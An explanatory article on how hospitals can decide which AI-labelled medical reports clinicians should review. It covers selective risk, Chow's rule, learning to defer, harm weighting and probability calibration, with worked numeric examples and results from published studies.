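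The 61 errors left after 100 reviews are 6.8 per cent of the unread reports but 6.1 per cent of all reports. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call the first figure selective risk and the second generalised risk. Selective risk is the relevant figure for a patient whose report nobody read. Generalised risk measures how often an error goes undetected across the hospital's whole caseload.

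Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AURC), which is the average residual error used earlier to compare OmniMed-Jev with a text model. In the 1,000-report example, the AURC is about 0.040, compared with 0.101 for a random order and 0.005 for a perfect one.

Traub and colleagues object that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. If an error moves from being the 500th most confident prediction to the most confident, it counts at every level of coverage, including the lowest, where it is one of only a few accepted predictions. Its contribution to AURC rises about elevenfold, while its contribution to their proposed replacement, the area under the generalised-risk curve, only doubles. When they compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, changing the measure substantially altered the ranking of the scores on five.

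The hospital would do better to compare candidate scores at the coverage it expects to use than to compare them by either area. With 100 reviews for 1,000 reports a day, it works at 90 per cent coverage. Both areas also average in performance at other levels, such as 10 per cent, where clinicians would be checking 900 reports a day.

### When a review is worth its cost

This section has so far assumed a fixed review budget. A hospital can also use Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, to decide how many reviews are worth paying for.

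Let *p* be the probability that a label is wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong label and *C* the cost of a review. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right. Leaving the label alone has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, and reviewing it costs *C*. A review is therefore worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*.

If an error costs as much as five reviews, the cut-off is one fifth, so clinicians should check every label with more than a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. The error rates in the three bands are 3, 20 and 40 per cent, which gives the following plans:

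| Cost of an error, in reviews | Review if the chance of error exceeds | Bands to review | Reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | Low | 100 |
| 10 | 10% | Low and middle | 300 |
| 50 | 2% | All | 1,000 |

The table can also be used to infer how much harm a review budget assigns to an error. Checking only the low band is the best plan if preventing an error is worth between 2.5 and 5 reviews. A hospital that believes preventing an error is worth as much as 50 reviews, but pays for 100 reviews a day, has a budget that contradicts its own view of the harm, and no ranking method will fix that. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) uses the economists' term "shadow price" for the cost implied by a capacity limit.

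Some hospitals will find it easier to agree on a review budget or a maximum residual error than on the cost of a mistake. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that all three starting points lead to the same strategy of ranking cases by expected loss and cutting the list at some point. The choice of starting point therefore affects only where the list is cut.

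The proof assumes that the true probabilities are known. When a hospital has only confidence scores, errors in those scores can put the cut-off in the wrong place even if the scores rank the cases correctly. The middle band's mean confidence of 0.88 implies that 12 per cent of its labels are wrong, but 20 per cent are. If the hospital treats one error as equivalent to seven reviews, a label is worth reviewing when its chance of being wrong is above about 14 per cent. Going by the confidence scores, the hospital would leave all 200 of the band's reports unreviewed and accept 40 errors, which are equivalent to 280 reviews, when checking every report would have taken only 200.

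*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) confirms that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each label. This helps if, for example, a model's confidence is too high for "no follow-up" but accurate for "urgent". The other remedy is to correct the probabilities.

### When cases wait in line

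Whether a case is worth reviewing also depends on how busy the reviewers are. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) extends Chow's rule to experts who have a queue of cases. The penalty for sending a case to an expert is the expert's time plus any added waiting, including delays to later cases. The confidence cut-off for review therefore falls as the queue grows. A doubtful report that would go to an expert when the queue is short may keep the AI's label when 40 others are waiting.

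Changing the review threshold over the day may minimise the total cost, but it makes a patient's chance of review depend on the time of the scan. For dangerous conditions, a hospital may prefer to keep the threshold fixed and call in more staff.

Saketos and colleagues also deal with a problem that affects any system that learns from its own reviews. The hospital finds out whether a label was right only if someone checks it. Suppose the software starts with no data on the middle band, and the first three labels it sends for review are all right. If the band's true accuracy is 80 per cent, this happens about half the time. Software that relied on those three results alone would estimate the accuracy at 100 per cent and stop sending reports from that band, so it would not collect the evidence that one in five labels is wrong.

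Their algorithm avoids this by acting on a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, which rises only as reviews accumulate. They tested it on medical exam questions with a small Qwen model. Accounting for the queue of waiting cases helped when experts fell behind, but made no difference when they could clear each case before the next arrived. The method assumes that the experts are always correct.

### Weighting errors by harm

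Missing an urgent finding can kill a patient, which is far worse than wasting an hour on an unnecessary routine appointment. The software can account for this by ranking cases by the probability of error multiplied by the harm the error would do. A label with a 0.04 chance of being wrong and a harm of 20 scores 0.8, while one with a 0.30 chance and a harm of 1 scores 0.3. Experts would therefore review the first case before the second, even though the model is more confident about the first.

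That order depends on a small probability being accurate. If the true chance of error in the first case is 0.01, its score falls to 0.2 and the second case should go first. The order switches when that chance drops below 0.015. Misjudging the chance of error by three percentage points reverses the order here, but would hardly matter for a case where the chance is near 0.30.

Harm weights can also make a review programme look worse by the usual measures. Suppose 100 of the 700 high-band reports concern patients with a history of cancer, and an error in one of them does 20 times the harm of an error in the low band. At the high band's 3 per cent error rate, reviewing those 100 reports finds three errors and prevents 60 units of harm. Reviewing the low band finds 40 errors but prevents only 40 units, so the weighted queue puts the cancer patients' reports first. If their error rate were actually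 1.5 per cent, reviewing them would prevent only 30 units, and it would be better to review the low band.

When there are more than two labels, the harm of an error depends on which label is the true one. Franc and colleagues' general formula multiplies the probability of each possible true label by the harm of giving the model's label instead, then adds the results to get the expected harm. The model labeled Report A from the opening example "no follow-up", with probabilities of 0.047 for routine and 0.017 for urgent. If missing a routine follow-up has a harm of 1 and missing an urgent one a harm of 20, the report's expected harm is 0.047 + 0.34, or about 0.39. If a false alarm has a harm of 1, a report labeled "urgent" with a probability of 0.60 has an expected harm of 0.40. The two reports therefore belong next to each other in the review queue, although their confidence scores are 0.94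 and 0.60.

The same weights may also change which label is best. Report B has probabilities of 0.490, 0.363 and 0.147. Labelling it "no follow-up" has an expected harm of 3.30, compared with 0.85 for "urgent". A hospital that trusts its weights should use them to choose labels before choosing which cases to review.

The model's output does not supply the weights. Franc and colleagues note that the burden of a rejection is hard to state when it is measured in different units from the harm of an error, such as staff time and injury. Existing treatment thresholds offer a starting point. For the ovarian tumour model ADNEX, the common recommendation was to perform the more extensive operation once the probability of cancer reached 10 per cent. At that probability there are nine benign tumours for every malignant one, so the recommendation implies that undertreating one cancer is about as bad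 as performing nine unnecessary extensive operations.

Where no such threshold exists, the clinicians who treat the condition can judge how many missed routine follow-ups would be as bad as one missed urgent finding. Patients should have a say too, since they bear the harm. The hospital, not the software's supplier, should approve the final figures, because these figures determine whose reports go unread.

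The group may not need to agree on an exact number. In the example with probabilities of 0.04 and 0.30, any weight above 7.5 gives the same order, so people who favour 10 would send the same case first as people who favour 30. Running a month of past cases with several sets of weights would show which disagreements change the queue. The hospital should also be able to change the weights later. *Removable Defects* (2026) treats the threshold for passing a case to a person as an economic quantity, and says a system is badly built if nobody can adjust it when the stakes change.

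### Reviewers who make mistakes

Experts also make mistakes. Suppose the reviewer is wrong on 10 per cent of reports in every band, and the reviewer's answer always replaces the model's.

| Confidence band | Reports | Errors with the model's label | Errors with the reviewer's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 21 | 70 |
| Middle | 200 | 40 | 20 |
| Low | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 101 | 100 |

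Review reduces errors in the low-confidence band from 40 to 10 but raises them in the high-confidence band from 21 to 70. The model and the reviewer are almost equally accurate overall, but splitting the cases between them leaves far fewer errors than using either alone. If the reviewer takes the low and middle bands and the model keeps the high band, 51 errors remain. With a budget of 100 reviews, 71 errors remain.

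The total number of errors falls from 101 with no review to 71 after 100 reviews and 51 after 300, but rises to 100 when the reviewer handles every case. An ordinary risk-coverage curve cannot show this rise because it counts errors only among the unreviewed cases, so more review can only look better.

In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, presented at the MICCAI medical imaging conference in 2024, Konuk, Welch and colleagues found the same pattern with real doctors. They used ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients in eight countries and treated the diagnosis from tissue samples as correct. Sixty-six doctors assessed the examinations, about 14 of them for each patient. The researchers trained seven kinds of model and simulated a policy in which the model decides the cases it is confident about and a doctor decides the rest.

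At its best referral rate, every combination of model and doctors did better than either alone, but referring more patients than that made the results worse. The best rate varied widely. One method had its highest F1 score when it referred 40 per cent of patients to doctors, and another when it referred 5 per cent. F1 combines the share of cancers found with the share of cancer diagnoses that are correct.

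Those two peaks differ less than they seem to. Averaged over all coverage levels from 50 to 100 per cent, the F1 of the seven methods lay between about 0.78 and 0.79, so the curves were close together. The main test set had only 278 patients, and chance could easily move the top of such a flat curve. The researchers also picked the best operating points after seeing the results, which somewhat inflates the combined results. The study is good evidence that a best referral rate exists, but it does not establish what that rate should be at another hospital.

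The best rate also changed with the setting. The combined system needed more input from doctors to perform well at hospitals whose data had not been used to train the models. Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on one hospital's data may not work at another, and recommend collecting local data to reset it.

These calculations assume that the doctor's answer replaces the model's. In practice, a doctor who sees the model's label may keep a correct one or accept a wrong one, and either would change the totals. Software can also treat the doctor's answer as evidence to weigh, an option that *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) explores.

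### Learning to defer

A flat 10 per cent error rate for reviewers is unrealistic, because cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. Suppose the 100 low-band reports are doubtful because the scans were blurred, and the reviewer gets 35 of them wrong. Review then cuts the errors only from 40 to 35. If the same reviewer is wrong on just 5 per cent of the middle band, 100 reviews there cut the errors from 20 to 5. Reviewing the middle band, where the model is more confident, would therefore remove three times as many errors for the same number of reviews.

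The useful quantity is therefore the difference between the model's chance of error and the reviewer's. Learning to defer, a method that Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced, trains a system to take both into account. Under Chow's rule every review has the same fixed cost. In learning to defer, that cost includes the loss expected from the expert's own decision on the case. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) writes it as a penalty if the expert is wrong plus a fixed fee. With equal penalties for the model's errors and the expert's, a review is worthwhile when

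(*p* of model error − *p* of expert error) × *L* > *C*.

If the expert's chance of error is the same on every case, this method ranks cases exactly as Chow's rule does. Madras and colleagues give an example where the rankings differ. A model is poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment, so an ordinary confidence rule would pass them to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should keep those cases despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues tested the method on partly synthetic data with simulated decision-makers, so their results show that it can work in principle but provide little evidence about real clinics.

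A hospital with a fixed review budget no longer needs to put a price on each review. Wu and colleagues prove that the best policy is to send the expert the cases where the expert's advantage over the model is largest, until the budget is used up. This holds even if the expert is better than the model on every case.

In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) tried this kind of ranking on retinal photographs from people with diabetes. Several doctors had graded each photograph, and the researchers treated a final grade agreed after discussion as correct. Doctors working alone were wrong on about 5.5 per cent of the photographs and the algorithm on about 4 per cent. Dividing the photographs between the doctors and the algorithm lowered the error rate to about 3.5 per cent. Part of the gain came from using the time freed by automation to give the remaining photographs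 to more than one doctor.

Raghu and colleagues trained two extra networks, one to predict the algorithm's errors and one to predict the doctors'. Ranking cases by these predictions beat both the doctors and the algorithm, and so did ranking by the algorithm's uncertainty alone, which needs no extra training. The uncertainty ranking picked out 35 per cent of the photographs, and the algorithm made no errors on that group. Using the two networks enlarged the group to 44 per cent. Ranking by the true error rates did much better than either method, so both missed most of the possible benefit.

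The main obstacle for a hospital is getting the training data. The method in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) learns from an expert's decisions on cases where the correct answer is also known. Most hospitals have a single reading per case and no independent check on it. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reports that training can succeed with substantially fewer expert answers, but some are still needed, and they go out of date as staff change.

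A hospital could use a smaller exercise to find out whether plain confidence ranking is good enough. Reviewers could label a random sample of cases from each confidence band without seeing the model's answers, and a panel or a later test result could settle who was right. If the reviewers' advantage over the model is largest in the low band, the hospital can review the least confident predictions first. If it is larger in the middle band, the hospital should start there.

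## Measuring and correcting calibration

A hospital that reviews a fixed number of cases a day and treats all errors as equally harmful can choose which ones to review using only the order of their confidence scores. A hospital needs accurate probabilities if some errors do more harm than others, if its review threshold is a probability, such as "review every label with more than a 20 per cent chance of being wrong", or if it wants to forecast how many errors remain in the unreviewed cases.

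In the 1,000-report example, the model's confidence implies 38 errors among the 900 unreviewed reports, well below the actual 61. Yet its expected calibration error (ECE), the most common summary of calibration, is only 0.028.

### Reliability diagrams and ECE

To check calibration, analysts sort past predictions with known correct answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's mean confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, so the points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. The example's three bands give points at (0.65, 0.60), (0.88, 0.80) and (0.98, 0.97). All are below the diagonal, which means the model is overconfident.

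Calibration can differ widely between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on US medical licensing questions. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93 per cent of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55 per cent of the time.

ECE reduces the diagram to one number. It averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

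ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy of bin − mean confidence of bin|

For the example, that is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.028. Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin (here 0.08), for high-risk uses where the worst case matters more than the average.

The ECE looks small because it is measured against all predictions, and only a small part of them are errors. Among the 900 unread reports, the confidence scores imply an error rate of 4.2 per cent, but the true rate is 6.8 per cent, an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 2.6 percentage points. A ratio shows the problem better. Van Calster and colleagues divide the number of events observed by the number predicted by the model's probabilities. For the ovarian tumour model ADNEX they found a ratio of 1.23, or 23 per cent more cancers than predicted. The same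 ratio for errors in the unread reports is 61 / 38, or about 1.6.

ECE also depends on how the predictions are binned. Suppose a model gives 100 predictions a confidence of 0.85 and gets 95 right, then gives another 100 a confidence of 0.95 and gets 85 right. With separate bins, the ECE is 0.10. If one bin covers everything from 0.8 to 1.0, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.90 and the ECE is zero, even though the model was less accurate on the group with higher confidence. Bins with very few predictions can inflate the ECE instead. A bin of ten predictions at 0.95 can have an accuracy of 0.9 or 1.0 but not 0.95, so even a calibrated model will show a gap.

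Equal-width bins, which Guo and colleagues used, work poorly for modern models because most predictions fall in the top bin. In the licensing-exam study by Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-4o's best review threshold rounded to 1.00, so a diagram with ten equal-width bins would put the answers just above and just below it in the same bin.

Adaptive binning sets the boundaries so that each bin holds the same number of cases. With ten bins of 100 reports, the lowest bin in the example would match the day's review budget. Van Calster and colleagues point out that cases with very different probabilities can still share a bin, and also describe replacing the bins with a smooth curve. The result then depends on how the analyst smooths the curve. Whichever method a hospital uses, it should put one boundary at its review cut-off so that it can compare predicted and actual errors among the reports that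 nobody will read.

### Calibrated and useless

Suppose a second model labels the 1,000 reports exactly as the first one does, but reports a confidence of 0.899, the overall accuracy, for every label. Its ECE is zero. If clinicians check 100 reports at random, its scores correctly predict an average of about 91 errors among the other 900. But because every score is the same, clinicians can't use the scores to choose which reports to check, so the 100 reviews catch about ten errors, compared with 40 under the first model's miscalibrated scores.

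Training a model only for calibration can similarly produce one that is well calibrated but no more accurate than chance. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, trained a language model on four-option questions with a loss that penalised only calibration error. The model drifted towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25 per cent.

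The Brier score (a mean squared error, so lower is better) penalises both poor calibration and poor separation. If every report in the example has its band's mean confidence, the first model scores 0.078 and the constant model 0.091. However, the score changes little when the miscalibration that distorts the forecast is corrected. Perfect calibration within the three bands would lower it only from 0.078 to 0.076, but would raise the predicted number of unread errors from 38 to the correct 61. The change in score is small because most of the score comes from uncertainty that the model cannot resolve within each band.

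Van Calster and colleagues likewise find that such overall measures are often less informative than separate checks of discrimination and calibration. The *Lancet Digital Health* version of their review, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), assesses 32 measures against two requirements. A measure should be "proper", meaning that incorrect probabilities cannot score better on average than the correct ones. It should also either reflect only statistical performance or correctly account for the consequences of different errors. Seventeen measures meet both requirements and 14 meet one. The F1 score, which Konuk and colleagues used to compare referral rates, meets neither.

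ADNEX shows why the first requirement matters. The model underestimated the risk of cancer, so Van Calster and colleagues corrected its probabilities. Calibration and every strictly proper measure improved, but most of the summary measures based on a 10 per cent threshold, including plain accuracy and F1, got markedly worse. The correction moved more women above the threshold, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Those summary measures don't account for how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm.

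The review recommends reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, the distribution of probabilities for patients with and without the disease, and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit. Net benefit weighs errors by the harms that the threshold implies. For ADNEX, the nine-to-one ratio described earlier means that undertreating one woman with cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary extensive operations. Before correction, ADNEX would have spared 296 women with benign tumours the extensive operation and undertreated 20 women with cancer. Those 20 offset 180 of the 296 avoided operations, so compared with operating extensively on all 894 women, using the model is equivalent to avoiding 116 unnecessary operations.

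### Calibration within each class

Good calibration overall can hide poor calibration for one label. Suppose that 600 of the 700 high-band reports are labeled "no follow-up" and 100 are labeled "routine follow-up", all with a confidence of 0.98. If nine of the first group and 12 of the second are wrong, accuracy across the band is 97%, one percentage point below the stated confidence. Accuracy for the "routine follow-up" labels is only 88%, so the hospital would expect two errors among those reports when there are actually 12.

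Researchers measure this in different ways, and the choice of method affects the result. For each class, Xiao and colleagues compare the probability the model gave that class with how often it was the right answer, then average the gaps across classes. Grouping cases by the label the model assigned, as in the example above, is the most direct check for a review queue because that label is available when the software sorts the cases.

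Grouping cases by their true label is riskier because it can show a gap between confidence and accuracy even when the probabilities are right. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 0.2 probability of disease, and 20 of them have it. The model labels all 100 "no disease" with a confidence of 0.8, and 80 labels are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But among the 20 patients with the disease, its accuracy is zero and its confidence is still 0.8, a gap of 80 percentage points. Lechuga López and colleagues found severe class-wise miscalibration in intensive-care data. Their general formula groups cases by predicted label, but the estimate they describe uses the "samples whose label is *c*", which seems to mean the true label. If it does, part of the gap it measures could come from the grouping.

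Calibration can also fail for particular groups of patients, so Van Calster and colleagues plotted ADNEX's calibration separately by menopausal status. They consider it practically impossible to achieve calibration for every combination of patient characteristics, so a hospital has to choose which groups to check.

### Temperature scaling

The standard corrections adjust the model's output without changing the model, using cases with known answers that were not used in training. The simplest is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 spreads the probabilities out, and one below 1 concentrates them. For example, in a yes-or-no task, a logit of 3 gives a probability of 0.95. A temperature of 2 reduces the logit to 1.5 and the probability to 0.82.

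Software chooses the temperature that minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Cross-entropy heavily penalises confident mistakes. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that, at the best temperature, the average loss on the known cases equals the loss expected from the model's adjusted probabilities. If a hospital has saved the probabilities of all the options but not the logits, it can get the same result by raising each probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescaling the results to add up to one.

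The method fits only one number, so it needs relatively little data, but the data must contain errors. If the model gets every case right, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, and the correction makes the model completely certain of every prediction. This can easily happen by chance, since a model that is right 97 per cent of the time will make no errors in about one in five samples of 50 reports. Mattei and Loureiro suggest barring temperatures below 1 so that the correction can never add confidence.

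Temperature scaling never changes which label a model ranks highest, and Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only correction linear in the logits with this property. In a yes-or-no task, it also keeps the cases in the same order of confidence, so it cannot improve a poorly ordered review queue. When Lechuga López and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts 25 conditions as separate yes-or-no questions, the model's AUROC, averaged over different levels of deferral, stayed at 0.705.

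With three or more labels, the order of the cases can change:

| Logits | Top probability, temperature 1 | Top probability, temperature 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, −5 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 4, 2, 2 | 0.79 | 0.45 |

At a temperature of 1, the first case has the lower confidence, so a clinician reviews it first, but at 4 the second case has the lower confidence. The order changes because the first case has one close alternative and a third label that is practically ruled out, while the second has two weaker alternatives, whose combined probability rises more as the probabilities spread out. A hospital that corrects such a model has to reorder its queue and reset its threshold. It could also rank cases by the ratio of the two largest probabilities, because changing the temperature doesn't affect that ranking.

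### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling leaves a yes-or-no probability of 0.5 unchanged, so it cannot correct a model whose probabilities are all too low. Platt scaling can, because it multiplies the logit by a fitted number *a* and adds a second fitted number *b* before converting the result to a probability with the sigmoid function.

ADNEX needed this kind of shift. Its probabilities had about the right spread, so changing the temperature would have done little. But Van Calster and colleagues estimated that its logits were too low by 0.81 on average. Adding 0.81 turns a predicted risk of 10 per cent into 20 per cent. It also raises every prediction between about 4.7 and 10 per cent above the 10 per cent threshold for the more extensive operation.

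If *a* is positive, Platt scaling preserves the order of an urgent-first queue, but the shift can reorder an uncertain-first one. Suppose two patients have disease probabilities of 0.88 and 0.27. A clinician reviews the second patient's case first because its probability is closer to 0.5. Subtracting 1.5 from both logits changes the probabilities to 0.62 and 0.08, which moves the first patient's case to the front without changing either predicted label.

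Matrix scaling, the fullest extension of the method to many labels, needs 12 parameters for three labels and 10,100 for a hundred. When Guo and colleagues fitted it to an image classifier with 100 labels, using 5,000 labelled images, the ECE rose from 0.165 to 0.255. Temperature scaling lowered the same classifier's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013.

Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never falls as the score increases. The height of each step is the observed accuracy of the cases on it. Because the method assumes no particular formula, it can correct irregular calibration errors, but it needs enough cases on every step. If the most confident cases in the sample happen to include no errors, the top step is exactly 1.00 and the software will predict no errors there. With several labels, developers usually fit one staircase per label, which can change which label ranks first.

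The steps also create ties. If isotonic regression gives all 200 middle-band reports a probability of 0.80, any useful order among them is lost. The hospital can avoid this by using the original scores to rank cases with the same label set and harms, and the corrected scores to forecast errors.

Results with recent language models favour methods that can shift the scores. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) compares ways of correcting the confidence that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini stated when labelling texts. The tasks covered included humour in edited headlines and the sense of control a text conveys.

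| ECE | Uncorrected | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 100 labels (Guo and colleagues) | 0.165 | 0.013 | not tested | 0.050 |
| GPT-5-mini, humour | 0.329 | 0.136 | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5-mini, sense of control | 0.624 | 0.351 | 0.005 | 0.011 |

On the sense-of-control task, Platt scaling produced scores that match the model's overall accuracy well but probably give a reviewer almost no help in choosing which answers to check. The figures are consistent with a model that was right about 15 per cent of the time. Temperature scaling could lower that model's confidence only to 0.5, which would leave a gap of 0.35 between confidence and accuracy. Platt scaling achieved a Brier score of 0.130, about the same as giving every answer a confidence of 0.15. The humour task gives much the same result.

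### What further training does to probabilities

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that newer image classifiers were more accurate than older ones but much more overconfident. They suggest that once a large network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by becoming more confident. During one stage of training, one network's test error fell from 29 to 27 per cent while its probability estimates got worse.

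Language models go through a further training stage that can have a similar effect. They first learn to predict the next token with cross-entropy, which favours accurate probabilities. Developers then train them to give answers that people prefer or that earn a reward. Suppose a model cannot tell a group of questions apart, and the right answer is A for 60 per cent of them and B for the rest. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.60. If the model instead earns one point per right answer and chooses A with probability *p*, its expected reward is 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 1. Taken alone, this reward pushes the model to choose A every time, and its token probability no longer reflects the 40 per cent chance of being wrong.

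According to Xiao and colleagues, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) was the first to report that calibration worsened after training on human feedback. They trace the effect to "preference collapse", in which a model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers favours one answer more strongly than people do. On multiple-choice questions, such models put most of their probability on one option, whether or not it is right.

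*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B, an open model, from different stages of training. The original model and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version that also went through preference training, which was significantly miscalibrated. The first two were trained with losses that reward accurate probabilities. The paper also finds that reasoning before answering can make otherwise well-calibrated models miscalibrated.

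The damage to calibration varies between models. Xiao and colleagues call it universal, but they chose four models for their notably poor calibration and left out Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B partly because it was fairly well calibrated. GPT-4 was also well calibrated on the licensing questions. A hospital therefore has to measure the calibration of the version it plans to use, and measure it again when the supplier updates the model.

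To restore calibration, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the four models on 3,000 questions with known answers, some of them medical, and compared this with temperature scaling. They then tested both methods on similar questions and on a separate set of school science questions.

| ECE | Similar: before | Similar: temperature | Similar: fine-tuned | Science: before | Science: temperature | Science: fine-tuned |
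|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Fine-tuning gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling for all four models on similar questions, but for three of them the difference was two points or less. On the science questions, fine-tuning was clearly better for two models and no better for the other two. When Xiao and colleagues measured calibration within each answer class, temperature scaling did better than this kind of fine-tuning for all four models on similar questions. They did not report whether either method improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones.

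A more intensive form of fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy on similar questions from 62 to 83 per cent, with an ECE of 0.09. This could be the better model for a hospital despite its worse calibration, because it makes fewer than half as many errors. Temperature scaling might also reduce its calibration error.

Stated confidence can improve with training too. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) asks a model for an answer and a confidence figure from 0 to 100, then reads the probability the model gives to each possible figure. The training loss is the average of the Brier scores for those figures, weighted by their probabilities. If the answer is wrong and the model would write "90" with probability 0.7 and "50" with probability 0.3, the loss is 0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.5², or about 0.64. The average loss is lowest when the model always writes the figure closest to its true chance of being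 right.

Li and colleagues trained three open models on one set of general-knowledge questions and tested them on that set and four others, none of them medical. Average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama and from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen. Unlike temperature scaling of a yes-or-no score, this training can change how cases rank by confidence, and the scores also separated right answers from wrong ones better afterward.

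Hospitals that rent a closed model usually cannot retrain it this way, so they have to correct its output instead. *DiCal* (2026) presents a method of doing this for models that have been through preference training, and warns that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong.

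## When the model is confident and wrong

A review queue that starts with the least confident predictions reaches confident errors last. In the 1,000-report example, the high band has 700 reports, with a mean confidence of 0.98 and 21 errors. If the score does not separate right from wrong predictions within that band, reviewers must check about 33 reports on average to find one error, compared with 2.5 in the low band.

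Some of these errors are expected, because even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 2 per cent of the labels it scores at 0.98, or 14 of the 700. After recalibration, the hospital would know to expect 21 errors instead of 14, but not which reports contain them. Finding those reports takes information from outside the score, and which information helps depends on why the model was wrong.

### Rare conditions

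When few patients have a condition, a model can give nearly everyone a low probability of having it and be right almost every time. The patients it misses then have scores similar to those of healthy patients.

Lechuga López and colleagues tested selective prediction on intensive-care patients, using models that predict which of 25 conditions each patient has. Their main model, MedFuse, combines a network that processes the patient's records over time with one that processes a chest X-ray. The software deferred the predictions with the highest entropy, and the researchers used AUROC to measure how well the model distinguished patients with each condition from those without it among the remaining cases. The selective AUROC figures below are averages over many deferral thresholds and all 25 conditions.

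| Model | AUROC, all cases | Selective AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.681 | 0.625 | 0.014 |
| X-rays only | 0.654 | 0.643 | 0.094 |
| MedFuse | 0.739 | 0.705 | 0.021 |
| MedFuse, temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 | 0.020 |
| MedFuse, rare positives upweighted | 0.742 | 0.764 | 0.049 |

AUROC should rise if deferral removes the hardest cases, but it fell for MedFuse, for two other methods of combining records with X-rays, and for both single-source models. Lechuga López and colleagues conclude that the models are often uncertain about correct predictions and confident about wrong ones, especially for rarer conditions. Upweighting, which gives mistakes on patients with a rare condition more weight in training, raised selective AUROC to 0.764 but more than doubled the calibration error.

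### What the lower AUROC means

A lower AUROC among the retained cases does not have to mean more errors. Deferral also changes which patients the AUROC compares. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives each of 1,000 patients one of three probabilities of stroke:

| Probability of stroke | Patients | Patients with stroke | Model's label | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 | stroke | 40 false alarms |
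| 0.04 | 400 | 16 | no stroke | 16 missed strokes |
| 0.01 | 500 | 5 | no stroke | 5 missed strokes |

The hospital can review 100 patients, and its choice has these effects on the rest:

| Patients reviewed | AUROC | False alarms left | Missed strokes left | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 40 | 21 | 6.1% |
| The 100 at 0.60 | 0.66 | 0 | 21 | 2.3% |
| 100 of those at 0.04 | 0.90 | 40 | 17 | 6.3% |

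An entropy rule selects the patients with a score of 0.60 for review. Reviewing them removes two thirds of the errors, but AUROC on the remaining patients drops from 0.89 to 0.66 because the reviewed group includes the 60 strokes that were easiest to tell apart from the healthy cases. The third row of the table has the best AUROC but the highest residual error.

The results for individual conditions fit this explanation. For acute cerebrovascular disease, which includes stroke and affected 8 per cent of patients in the training data, MedFuse's AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.560. For fluid and electrolyte disorders, which affected 45 per cent, it rose from 0.718 to 0.755. When a condition is common, deferring predictions in the middle of the range leaves clear cases at both ends. Rarity does not fully explain the differences, though, because conduction disorders of the heart affected only 11 per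 cent of patients and their AUROC barely changed (0.824 to 0.826).

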